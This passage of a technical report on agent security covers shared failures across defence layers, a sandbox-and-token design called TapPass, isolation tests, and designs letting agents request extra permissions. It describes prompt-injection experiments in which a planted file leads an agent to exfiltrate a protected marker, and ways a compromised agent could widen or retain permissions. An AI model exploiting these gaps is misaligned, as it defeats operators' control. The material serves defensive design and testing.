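P is the chance that the whole system fails to stop the request, and c is the chance of a shared failure that defeats every layer. If no shared failure occurs, p1, p2 and p3 are the chances that the library, the network rules and the token check, respectively, fail to stop the request. The kernel filter and the proxy count as one layer because a hole in either lets the request out. These are all chances that a given setup has a hole, not chances per request, because a missing scope check is missing every time the attacker tries.

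For an agent that can write code, p1 is 1, since the library doesn't restrict code that bypasses it. Suppose p2 is 0.05 and p3 is 0.02. These values are invented, but they show how the formula behaves:

| Chance of a shared failure (c) | P | P if the token check fails half as often |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0010 | 0.0005 |
| 0.01 | 0.0110 | 0.0105 |

A 1% chance of a shared failure makes the system about 11 times as likely to fail. Improving the token check then barely helps, because most of the remaining risk comes from the shared failure. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (Sakharov, 2026), a paper about safety at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, uses a similar formula for two protective barriers, and there too a small shared cause can outweigh everything else.

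An experiment in *Beyond Guardrails* supports setting p1 to 1. Silva, Carvalho and Feitosa gave an agent on OpenShell a repository with a file that told it to read a protected marker and send it to a server. In one setup, they removed several of the agent's tools but left the sandbox's permissions unchanged. Their own test programs, run directly in that environment, could still read the marker, contact the server and start new processes in all three repetitions. The agent obtained the marker in 6 of 10 runs, the same as with all its tools. When they protected the file containing the marker, the agent tried to read it in 8 of 10 runs and never succeeded. They used one small model, so the rates may not apply to other agents.

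A realistic value for c is harder to find. Engineers often use the beta factor, the share of a component's failures that come from a cause it shares with its backups. According to *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026), this share is roughly 1% to 10% for well-designed redundant equipment and higher if the components share their design, environment or maintenance. If 10% of the token check's failures were shared, c would be about 0.002 and P about 0.003. The shared failures would still account for about two thirds of the risk.

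Those figures are for physical equipment. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) studied a case closer to agent permissions, testing security checks on 560 actions that they should block. The checks were a set of fixed text-matching rules and several language models acting as judges.

| Pair of checks | Missed by each check alone | Expected joint misses if independent | Actual joint misses |
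|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

The rules and the judge failed almost independently, but the two judges often missed the same actions. This suggests that a company should combine different kinds of checks, such as the network rules and the token check. Yang also found that improving one check doesn't always improve the whole system. Extra rules for cloud services reduced the rule set's misses by 20% but caught none of the actions that all three judges on a panel had missed.

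This comparison needs care because Yang didn't test network filters or tokens. Nobody adapted the actions to get past the checks either, whereas an attacker who knows the layers will look for whatever they have in common.

### Shared causes and how to separate them

TapPass presents it as an advantage that an operator can change one rule and update every enforcement point. But one mistake also reaches all of them. For example, an operator might set up the support agent by copying the policy of an IT agent that is allowed to edit policies. The new policy would add `admin.example.com` to the network rules and `policy:write` to the token. Both layers would then work as configured, and neither would stop the request.

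| Shared cause | What it can defeat | How to separate the layers |
|---|---|---|
| One wrong policy | Network rules and token scope | Add fixed refusals that no agent's policy can change |
| One host daemon | Kernel filter, local proxy and file restrictions | Put a second firewall on another machine |
| One policy-signing key | File and network rules on every host | Issue tokens from a separate service with its own key |

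*Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (2022), a study of digital control systems in nuclear power plants, separates the cause of a shared failure from the coupling factor that lets the cause affect several components. A company can't prevent every mistake in a policy, but it can remove the coupling by making some rules independent of the policy.

Two fixed rules would have stopped the copied policy from giving the support agent admin access. The admin API could reject every token issued to a sandbox, whatever its scope, and a firewall outside the agent's machine could block all traffic from agents to the admin API. A different person should maintain each rule, so that one person can't remove both by mistake. Sakharov describes a similar safety system in CERN's ATLAS detector, which can shut equipment down independently of the software that normally runs it.

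If an attacker took over the host daemon, the second firewall would leave a network barrier in place alongside the token check.

TapPass signs policies and tokens with different keys, but the control plane uses both. In the planned process, the control plane issues an agent's tokens and then signs the policy. If one program holds both keys, an attacker who takes it over can loosen the network rules and create an admin token. Separate services with separate logins would prevent an attacker from doing both with one break-in.

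CrowdStrike's *Secure Agent Harness Execution* describes seven layers that the security company calls independent, but one supervisor process applies the kernel restrictions, runs the proxy, adds credentials and keeps the audit log. A flaw in that process could affect all four. The virtual machines and outer firewall are better separated from that process. CrowdStrike also says that some layers may be inactive in a given experiment, so an operator should count only the layers that are running. The company reports that none of its offensive agents has escaped, but doesn't say how many tests this covers.

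### Judging TapPass's attacker table

TapPass lists what an attacker who controls the agent process can and can't do. The list is a set of design goals, since the components behind several of the claims don't exist yet. Each claim also depends on an assumption:

| Claim | What must be true | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Can't change the policy | The agent can't write to the file or to the policy's source, and the kernel has no exploitable flaw | Reasonable with a correct setup |
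| Can't forge a policy update | The signing key is secret, and the host has the right public key | The best-supported claim |
| Can't reach the admin API | The network rules exclude it | Not supported by the sample allowlist |
| Can't replay an older policy | The host remembers its current version | Reasonable, with a gap after re-enrolment |
| Can't read other agents' data | Each agent has its own user, group and view of the file system | Reasonable, but one host daemon serves them all |
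| Can use current tokens for about five minutes | The attacker has copied a token and left the process | Too optimistic if the attacker stays |
| Can try forbidden tools, which the gateway refuses | No tool is reachable except through the gateway | Depends on the network rules |
| Can trigger the loop guard | The loop guard exists and is running | Still on TapPass's list of things to build |

TapPass's claim that the agent can't reach the admin API is the weakest as written. Until TapPass removes the wildcard from the allowlist, it would be more accurate to say that the API refuses the agent's token.

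The gap in the replay claim comes from TapPass's tentative plan to re-enrol hosts after long outages. A newly enrolled host may have no record of the last version it applied, so for a moment only the five-minute expiry stops it from accepting an older policy. The control plane could include the current version number in the enrolment response to close the gap.

Members of a policy file's group can read the tokens in it. If every agent on a machine belonged to the same group, only their separate views of the file system would stop one agent from reading another's tokens. Giving each agent its own group makes file permissions a second barrier.

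The loop guard stops a session when an agent repeats an action too often. An attacker could trigger it to interrupt the agent's work, but this wouldn't give the agent any new permissions.

The table doesn't include attacks that misuse the agent's existing permissions or try to get a person or another program to widen them.

### Tests that must fail for the agent

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes a misconfiguration that left internet access open in evaluations that should have had none. This is a good reason to verify isolation before relying on it.

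The operator should run the tests with ordinary programs instead of asking the model to attempt an attack. In Silva and colleagues' most permissive setup, a direct test reached the server every time, but the agent contacted it in only 1 of 10 runs. A test that relied on the model would usually have failed to show that the network was open.

A refusal also needs a known cause. In the setup with fewer tools, the agent attempted network operations in five runs and the server received nothing. Silva and colleagues couldn't tell whether a rule had blocked them or the agent had simply made a mistake in the request. Each test below therefore includes a comparison that should succeed:

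| Test | Required result | Comparison that should succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Send an admin request from inside the sandbox with the agent's token | The kernel or proxy refuses it, and the admin API receives nothing | The same program reaches the gateway |
| Send the same request from outside the network filter | The admin API refuses it and raises an alert | The request works with an operator's token |
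| Connect from the sandbox to a host that isn't on the list | The host receives nothing | The host answers another machine |
| Send the host daemon an older policy | The daemon keeps the current policy and logs the refusal | The daemon accepts a newer one |
| Start the agent on a machine without Landlock | The agent doesn't start | The agent starts once Landlock is on |

The token check needs its own test outside the network filter. Inside the sandbox, the filter blocks the admin request whether the server checks the token correctly or accepts every token, so the operator might discover a missing check only after the filter had also failed.

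The audience check can hide a missing scope check in the same way. The operator should therefore also test a special token that has the admin API as its audience but no admin scope:

```python
import httpx

URL = "https://admin.test.example.com/api/v1/admin/policies"
CHANGE = {"agent": "test-agent", "allow": ["send_mail"]}

def status(token):
    headers = {"Authorization": f"Bearer {token}"}
    return httpx.post(URL, json=CHANGE, headers=headers).status_code

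assert status(AGENT_TOKEN) in (401, 403)   # an ordinary agent token
assert status(NO_SCOPE_TOKEN) == 403       # right audience, no admin scope
assert status(OPERATOR_TOKEN) == 200       # the request itself is valid
```

This test should run against a copy of the control plane, because a missing check would let it change a real policy. The agent's token must be fresh, since an expired one would also produce a 401. The operator should repeat the test for every admin operation, because a developer may have forgotten the scope check on only one.

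The replay test can also pass for the wrong reason. A policy saved last week has expired, so the daemon would reject it even if the version check didn't work. The tester should issue version 16, then version 17, and resend version 16 before its five minutes are up. Resending it again after restarting the daemon, still within the five minutes, shows whether the daemon keeps the version number across a restart. The tester also has to use the daemon's authenticated connection, or the daemon may refuse the connection without checking the policy.

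To test the connection to an unlisted host, the tester should use a server they control and check its log. They should also try the hostname, the IPv4 and IPv6 addresses, and both TCP and UDP, because a rule may cover only some of them.

TapPass's current plan would fail the last test because it lets an agent start without Landlock, with a warning. TapPass's *Q9 — How do we enforce policy on the host?* tentatively favours refusing to start an agent if any local layer fails to apply. The company should adopt that rule for production. The host daemon should also confirm that each layer is active, since a missing layer produces no report. TapPass has not yet settled how its dashboard should show which defences are off.

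TapPass's demonstration script includes a version of the test for unlisted hosts, but its test of whether an agent can ask for more permissions is much weaker. It calls `request_more_scopes()` and gets a Python error, which confirms only that the library lacks that function. The script never sends an admin request with the agent's token, which is the test that matters most for an agent that can run code.

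The operator should automate these tests and run them before the first deployment and after every change to the policy format, the proxy, the admin API or the kernel. The tests inside the sandbox need to run on each type of machine the company uses, because a laptop and a server may not enforce the same rules. If a test shows that a layer allows a request it should block, the operator should stop the affected agents until someone has fixed that layer, even if the other layers still block the request.

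## Designs in which the agent may ask

The support agent doesn't need to ask for more permissions because its job is the same every day. Other agents have less predictable work. A coding agent that needs only read access to summarise open issues may next be told to fix a failing build, which requires write access, or to work on a different project.

### The case for letting an agent ask

When an operator doesn't know the tasks in advance, narrow fixed permissions will often leave the agent unable to finish a task. Fixed permissions wide enough for every task stay in place even during tasks that don't need them, and an attacker can use them through an injected instruction. An agent that can ask for more permissions needs to hold the wider ones only when a task requires them, so asking can improve security as well as convenience.

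Wide permissions are common, and agents use them. Parkinson and colleagues cite an analysis of 447,000 GitHub workflows, which found that 99.8% had more permissions than they needed. In another study they cite, 6 of 11 agents chose an over-privileged tool in more than 30% of cases when one with fewer privileges would have worked.

*Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) compared the options using Portico, a program that sits between a coding agent and its tools. In one set of 37 tasks, the agent often needed files outside its starting permissions. A separate set of 17 scenarios placed forbidden but tempting resources within reach. The main model was Qwen3-Coder 30B, with five runs per task.

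| Setup | Tasks completed | Runs with a forbidden action, in the separate scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions, no requests | 21% | 0% |
| Broad fixed list | 97% | 82% |
| Narrow permissions, with requests | 87% | 0% |

The zeros show that Portico enforces its rules, but not that the rules were right, because Santos-Grueiro used the same rules to score the runs. The 21% also comes from tasks designed to need extra permissions. In a third set, where ordinary tasks came with hostile or misleading text, the version that couldn't request permissions completed 94%, and the version that could completed 100%. How much never asking lowers the completion rate therefore depends mostly on how often the agent's work needs permissions it didn't start with.

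A developer who can't get the agent a permission officially may give it their own login or turn off the sandbox. Nobody records such a change, and it may never be reversed. If the agent can request permissions, the system can record each grant and end it on time, but an attacker who controls the agent can make requests too.

### Asking for more scope in the Model Context Protocol

The tool standard MCP has a request procedure called step-up authorization. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the July revision of the specification, describes it for servers that the client reaches over HTTP. For an agent that can read files but not write them, it works like this:

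1. The client calls a tool that writes a file.
2. The server returns a 403 error marked `insufficient_scope`, with the name of the missing scope, `files:write`.
3. The client adds this scope to those it has already requested, and asks the authorization server, which issues tokens, for a new token covering all of them.
4. The authorization server asks the user for consent if its rules require it.
5. The client repeats the call with the new token.

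Keeping the earlier scopes in step 3 prevents the client from losing permissions it still needs, but permissions also tend to accumulate during a long session.

The authorization server decides whether to grant the agent's request, often together with the user. The specification lets whoever builds the server choose its internal rules. If those rules let the server grant scopes without anyone's approval, a compromised agent can obtain them immediately. The operator should configure the authorization server to limit each client to a list of allowed scopes.

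A scope also doesn't show that anyone is still watching the agent. An article on the WorkOS website describes an agent that calls a tool to delete a production database, using an admin scope the user granted three hours earlier. The server accepts the call because the token is valid and its scope is sufficient. Servers should require fresh confirmation for calls like this.

Some clients don't support the procedure well. In *MCP step‑up consent not exposed for insufficient scope* (2026), a user of the code editor Cursor reports having to log out completely and repeat the consent process to add a scope. This is only one report, but such an obstacle gives users a reason to grant every scope at the start.

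Step-up also affects operators who don't want a request path, because a standard MCP client may contain an equivalent of the `request_more_scopes()` function that TapPass bans. The specification allows clients that act on their own behalf, rather than for a user, to stop when they lack a scope, and the support agent's client should do so. Compromised code could still start step-up, so the network rules should block the authorization server, and that server should refuse to give sandboxes wider tokens. These restrictions don't hinder the support agent, because it gets its tokens through the host.

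### AgentBound: consent within a declared manifest

*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) adapts Android's permission system to MCP servers, which often run on a user's machine with all the user's rights. Each server comes with a manifest file in which its developer lists the access it needs, choosing from 18 capabilities such as reading files or making outgoing connections.

To start the server, an agent turns these general capabilities into specific permissions, such as read access to one folder. The user approves them in a dialog, and AgentBound then starts the server in a container with only that access. If the agent asks for a kind of access that the manifest doesn't list, AgentBound stops the run.

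The developer therefore limits which permissions the agent can request, and the user decides which of those to grant. A compromised agent could request access to a more sensitive folder than the task requires and get it if the user agrees. Bühler and colleagues assume that the agent behaves as intended and that the server may be malicious, so the agent still needs its own sandbox. The operator should also review each manifest, because a malicious developer could declare every capability.

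AgentBound installs the server's package before it restricts the network, so malicious code in the package could connect elsewhere. Installing the package in advance, on a machine that holds no sensitive data, would be safer.

To make adoption easier, Bühler and colleagues had language models write manifests for 296 popular servers and sent 96 of the manifests to the servers' developers. The developers who replied judged 80.9% of the manifests correct without changes and confirmed that the 18 capabilities covered everything their servers needed. A person should check each manifest before use, since about one in five needed correction. Enforcing the limits added 0.6 milliseconds on average.

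### AgentCap: a token for each approved call

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AgentCap*, make the agent request permission for every tool call. The agent submits the tool's name, the arguments and a purpose. A policy engine issues a short-lived token if the request meets seven conditions:

- AgentCap hasn't locked the agent out.
- The tool is in the catalogue.
- Protected arguments come from a trusted source.
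- The policy allows the stated purpose.
- The agent's trust score is high enough.
- The agent already holds any tokens that this call depends on.
- The new token wouldn't complete a forbidden combination.

A gateway checks the token before it forwards the call. If the company decided to let the support agent send mail, a rule modelled on AgentCap's banking example could look like this:

```
grant send_mail {
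  action: write
  resource: "mail/outbound"
  intent: [answer_ticket]
  trust: >= 0.5
  requires: [read_ticket]
  ttl: 30s
  budget: 1
  bound_params: [recipient]
}
```

The token would allow one message within 30 seconds. The last line makes AgentCap check where the recipient's address came from. The company could mark its customer database as trusted and the text of tickets as untrusted, so that text injected into a ticket couldn't supply the recipient's address.

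No person takes part while the agent runs, and the operator's policy is the only limit. The stated purpose is a weak check because the model supplies it. A compromised agent can therefore make any call the policy would approve, so the closure test described earlier should treat the permissions for those calls as already held.

The trust score limits repeated attempts. It starts at 0.8, and each refusal or suspicious result multiplies it by 0.7. After three in a row the score is 0.8 × 0.7³ = 0.274, and AgentCap revokes all the agent's tokens and isolates the agent. Each normal result closes 1% of the gap between the score and 1.

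The banking example requires a score of at least 0.8 for payments. With the default settings, one refusal would lower a new agent's score to 0.56 and block payments until 79 normal results had followed. Operators should therefore set the threshold somewhat below the starting score, as in the rule above.

Because fixed rules decide every request, software can check in advance which capabilities an agent could hold. It could not predict what a person would approve. For a customer-service policy with eight capabilities, Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's analyser checked all 28 pairs and found that the rules prohibited six. No permitted combination gave the agent both sensitive data and a way to send it out. The analyser also found that no agent could use `delete_customer`, because two of its rules contradicted each other.

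The checks add little delay. Over 10,000 repetitions, issuing a token took a median of 66.9 microseconds and verifying it took 79.9, or about 0.15 milliseconds in total. The effects on attacks and ordinary work were larger:

| Test and model | Attack success without AgentCap | Attack success with AgentCap | Drop in ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% | 5.1% | 3.1 points |
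| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% | 0% | 7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% | 8.6% | 11.7 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% | 0% | 5.9 points |

Each figure comes from a single run. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao also wrote the policies from the benchmarks' own tool and task descriptions, so they knew what kinds of work to allow. The results are weaker evidence about agents whose tasks nobody can predict, and those agents most need to ask.

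### Portico: permission for one phase of a task

Portico's requests are about a stage of the work rather than a single call. A written contract for each task lists the starting permissions, the extra permissions the agent may request, the events that end them, and what is always forbidden. In Santos-Grueiro's main example, an agent adds a timeout setting to one file and has to carry it over to a second:

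1. The agent starts with access to the first file, its test and the command that runs the test.
2. It tries to read some packaging notes. The contract forbids this, so Portico refuses.
3. It requests the second file. The contract allows this, so Portico issues a handle, a reference that works only for that file and the permitted operation.
4. The agent edits the file through the handle.
5. Portico runs the tests, and when they pass it cancels the handle.
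6. If the agent tries the old handle again, Portico refuses.

Portico decides according to the contract and ignores the agent's reasons. The agent can't end or extend a grant by claiming its work is complete. Only trusted events count, such as a test result that Portico observed or a decision by a logged-in person.

A compromised agent can obtain any extra permission that the contract offers at that stage. It may be able to keep that permission, at least until that stage of the task ends, by keeping the tests from passing. Contracts should therefore also include a time limit. Portico covers only calls that go through it, so the agent still needs the network and file restrictions.

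To test the effect of ending grants, Santos-Grueiro built a version of Portico that gave the same permissions at the same moments but never withdrew them. It allowed all 10 later attempts to reuse a permission, and Portico refused all 10. Both results follow from the designs, so the effect on completion is more informative. In an additional test on real software projects, the version that kept permissions completed all 42 runs and Portico completed 31. The other 11 failed because a contract ended a permission too early or had no trusted way to renew it, or because the model didn't request it again.

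### Making an approval cover only what someone approved

In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) used a system with four roles to test a way of ensuring that only the approved action runs. A planner drafts each action, and a policy gate allows it, refuses it or refers it to a person. If the person doesn't answer in time, the system refuses the action. An executor runs approved actions, and an auditor reviews the log.

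The main security test used 117 disguised commands that the system should have blocked, and a separate set of 54 harmless tasks measured the cost:

| Setup | Disguised commands allowed | Harmless tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 98.3% | 0% |
| Text rules for commands | 43.6% | 0% |
| All four roles | 30.8% | 0% |
| All four roles and a sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

Jing counted every referral to a person as an approval, so the figures show what remains if the person always says yes. The sandbox lowered the figure from 30.8% to 7.7%. An operator who adds a request path should therefore keep the fixed restrictions underneath it.

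The tasks were refused because the gate and the sandbox had different rules for where the agent could write. Generating both sets of rules from the same policy would help avoid this.

The figures in the sandbox row come from a model of the sandbox's behaviour. When Jing ran commands against the real sandbox, 5 of the 66 that could be evaluated (7.6%) took effect. This is close to the model's 7.7%, but the model had predicted that different commands would take effect, so its figure is only a rough estimate. Jing is an independent researcher who worked alone and tested one Windows machine.

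The tests exposed two faults in how approvals worked. An early version checked the description of an action but not the file it would run, so someone could replace the file after approval. Checking the file's exact contents just before execution raised the block rate for such tampering attempts from 61.3% to 90.3%. Another version accepted the same approval more than once. Making approvals single-use raised the block rate for reuse attempts from 77.8% to 100%. Any system that lets an agent request permissions should include both safeguards.

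Software should also decide which actions need approval. Jing gave three language models written instructions to require approval for dangerous actions, then presented each case five times. Depending on the model, the repeated answers agreed in only 48.7% to 71.3% of cases.

### How people handle frequent prompts

Parkinson and colleagues cite a vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. Most of those requests may have been reasonable, so the figure doesn't prove that users were careless. But if users approved malicious requests at the same rate, the prompts would stop only 7% of them.

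How often people approve malicious requests is still unknown. Jing didn't measure human decisions, and Parkinson and colleagues leave the question to future user studies. They suggest comparing individual prompts with grouped requests that come with an explanation. Until someone measures the approval rate, operators shouldn't rely on a prompt as the only barrier to a serious action.

Showing users fewer prompts probably helps, because they can then give each one more attention. Written rules can settle routine requests, as in AgentCap and Portico, and leave the unusual ones to a person. AgentBound's users may see more prompts, since they have to approve permissions again on each run if the folders keep changing.

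### Comparing the designs

| Design | What a compromised agent can gain by asking | Effect on ordinary tasks | Work for people | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No request path | Nothing, unless it persuades someone | Small for fixed jobs, large for varied ones | Editing the policy when the job changes | Policy changes by operators |
| MCP step-up | Any scope that the server or user approves | Depends on the client's support for it | Consent to new scopes | Depends on the authorization server |
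| AgentBound | Access that the user approves within the manifest | Servers run without changes | Reviewing manifests and approving folders | Manifest listing the limits |
| AgentCap | Any call the policy approves | 3 to 12 points fewer completed | Writing detailed policies | Every approval and refusal, with reasons |
| Portico | Extra permissions in the contract, until they end | 87% completed, against 97% with a broad fixed list | Writing a contract for each kind of task | Every request, grant and withdrawal |

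The percentages come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the designs. None of the tests measured how long it takes to write good policies or contracts, which could be the largest burden for a small team.

AgentCap and Portico keep the most detailed records, but a system is easier to monitor when agents can't request permissions. Any change to an agent's permissions that doesn't match an operator's edit is then reason for an alarm. When agents can make requests, permissions change all the time, and a reviewer has to work out which changes were legitimate.

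Detailed logs can also be incomplete. Jing's system lost 9.66% of log entries when two programs wrote at once and 31.32% when eight did, with no error message in either case. A file lock stopped the losses but made each write take about 4.5 times as long. Operators should test logging under a realistic load before they rely on it to investigate requests.

### Requests below a fixed ceiling

A company can allow requests and still set a limit that no request can raise. Parkinson and colleagues propose a design of this kind, called elastic least privilege, which has three levels. Their example is a coding agent with access to public and private repositories:

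| Level | Who sets it | What it contains in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, always available | The agent's owner | Reading issues in two public repositories |
| Envelope, available on request | The agent's owner | Reading and changing code in 50 repositories, opening pull requests |
| Ceiling, which requests can't exceed | The security team | No deletions, no administrative changes, no forbidden combinations |

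A session may combine any two of untrusted input, sensitive data, and a way to send information out or change something, but never all three. A permission counts toward this limit even after it ends, because the data may still be in the model's context. For example, a support agent that had read untrusted tickets and private customer records couldn't get permission to send external mail, however urgent the request seemed.

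Within the envelope, each extra permission is a lease that expires, and holding it uses up a budget. The cost per minute is:

cost = s · (h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + …)

Each w measures how powerful one permission is, for example 1 for reading and 3 for writing. Each h starts at 1 and is higher for a request that follows many others. The factor s is 1.5 if the session has one of the three risky properties and 3 if it has two. An agent that has read untrusted text and private code therefore uses at least 3 units a minute to read another private repository and at least 9 to write to one. The example budget holds 600 units and refills at 5 a minute. When the budget reaches zero, the agent loses all its extra permissions.

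In a simulated attack, an injected instruction made the agent collect private code and try to publish it. The agent got read access to eight private repositories, for 11 to 18 minutes each, before the budget ran out. The ceiling blocked both attempts to publish. The owner received one grouped request covering 22 further repositories.

Parkinson and colleagues chose the numbers to illustrate the idea and haven't built the system. They note that an agent can disclose data in seconds, so the budget limits how long it has access but not how much harm it does. Irreversible actions should be above the ceiling or require approval each time. An attacker could also use up the budget to block legitimate work, so the operator should investigate when it runs out unexpectedly.

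TapPass's design could include a request path of this kind without giving the agent access to the admin API. The client library would get one function, which accepts a number of minutes and a permission from a fixed list. A separate service would check the request against the ceiling, and any new permission would arrive in the next signed policy. That service must not be able to change the ceiling. The operator should test this by requesting a permission above the ceiling, approving the request, and confirming that the agent still doesn't get the permission.

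### Which deployments each choice fits

The support agent should have no way to request more permissions, because it would gain little from asking and its operator can edit the policy on the rare occasions when its job changes. The same applies to most agents that run unattended on a fixed routine.

A coding agent that works across many projects is better suited to Portico's temporary grants under a fixed ceiling, because its needs vary and a passing test clearly signals that a permission can end. Administrative access and the company's most sensitive repositories should stay above the ceiling.

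MCP step-up suits a personal assistant whose user is present and connecting their own accounts. If the assistant also runs tool servers on the user's computer, AgentBound can confine them. AgentCap fits an unattended agent that makes many similar but consequential calls, such as payments, because the operator can write the rules in advance and nobody has to answer prompts.

For exploratory work, where nobody can list the useful permissions beforehand, a separate environment with broad fixed permissions and no sensitive data is probably better than repeated permission requests. Operators who aren't sure whether an agent needs a way to request permissions can start without one and count how many legitimate tasks fail for lack of a permission.
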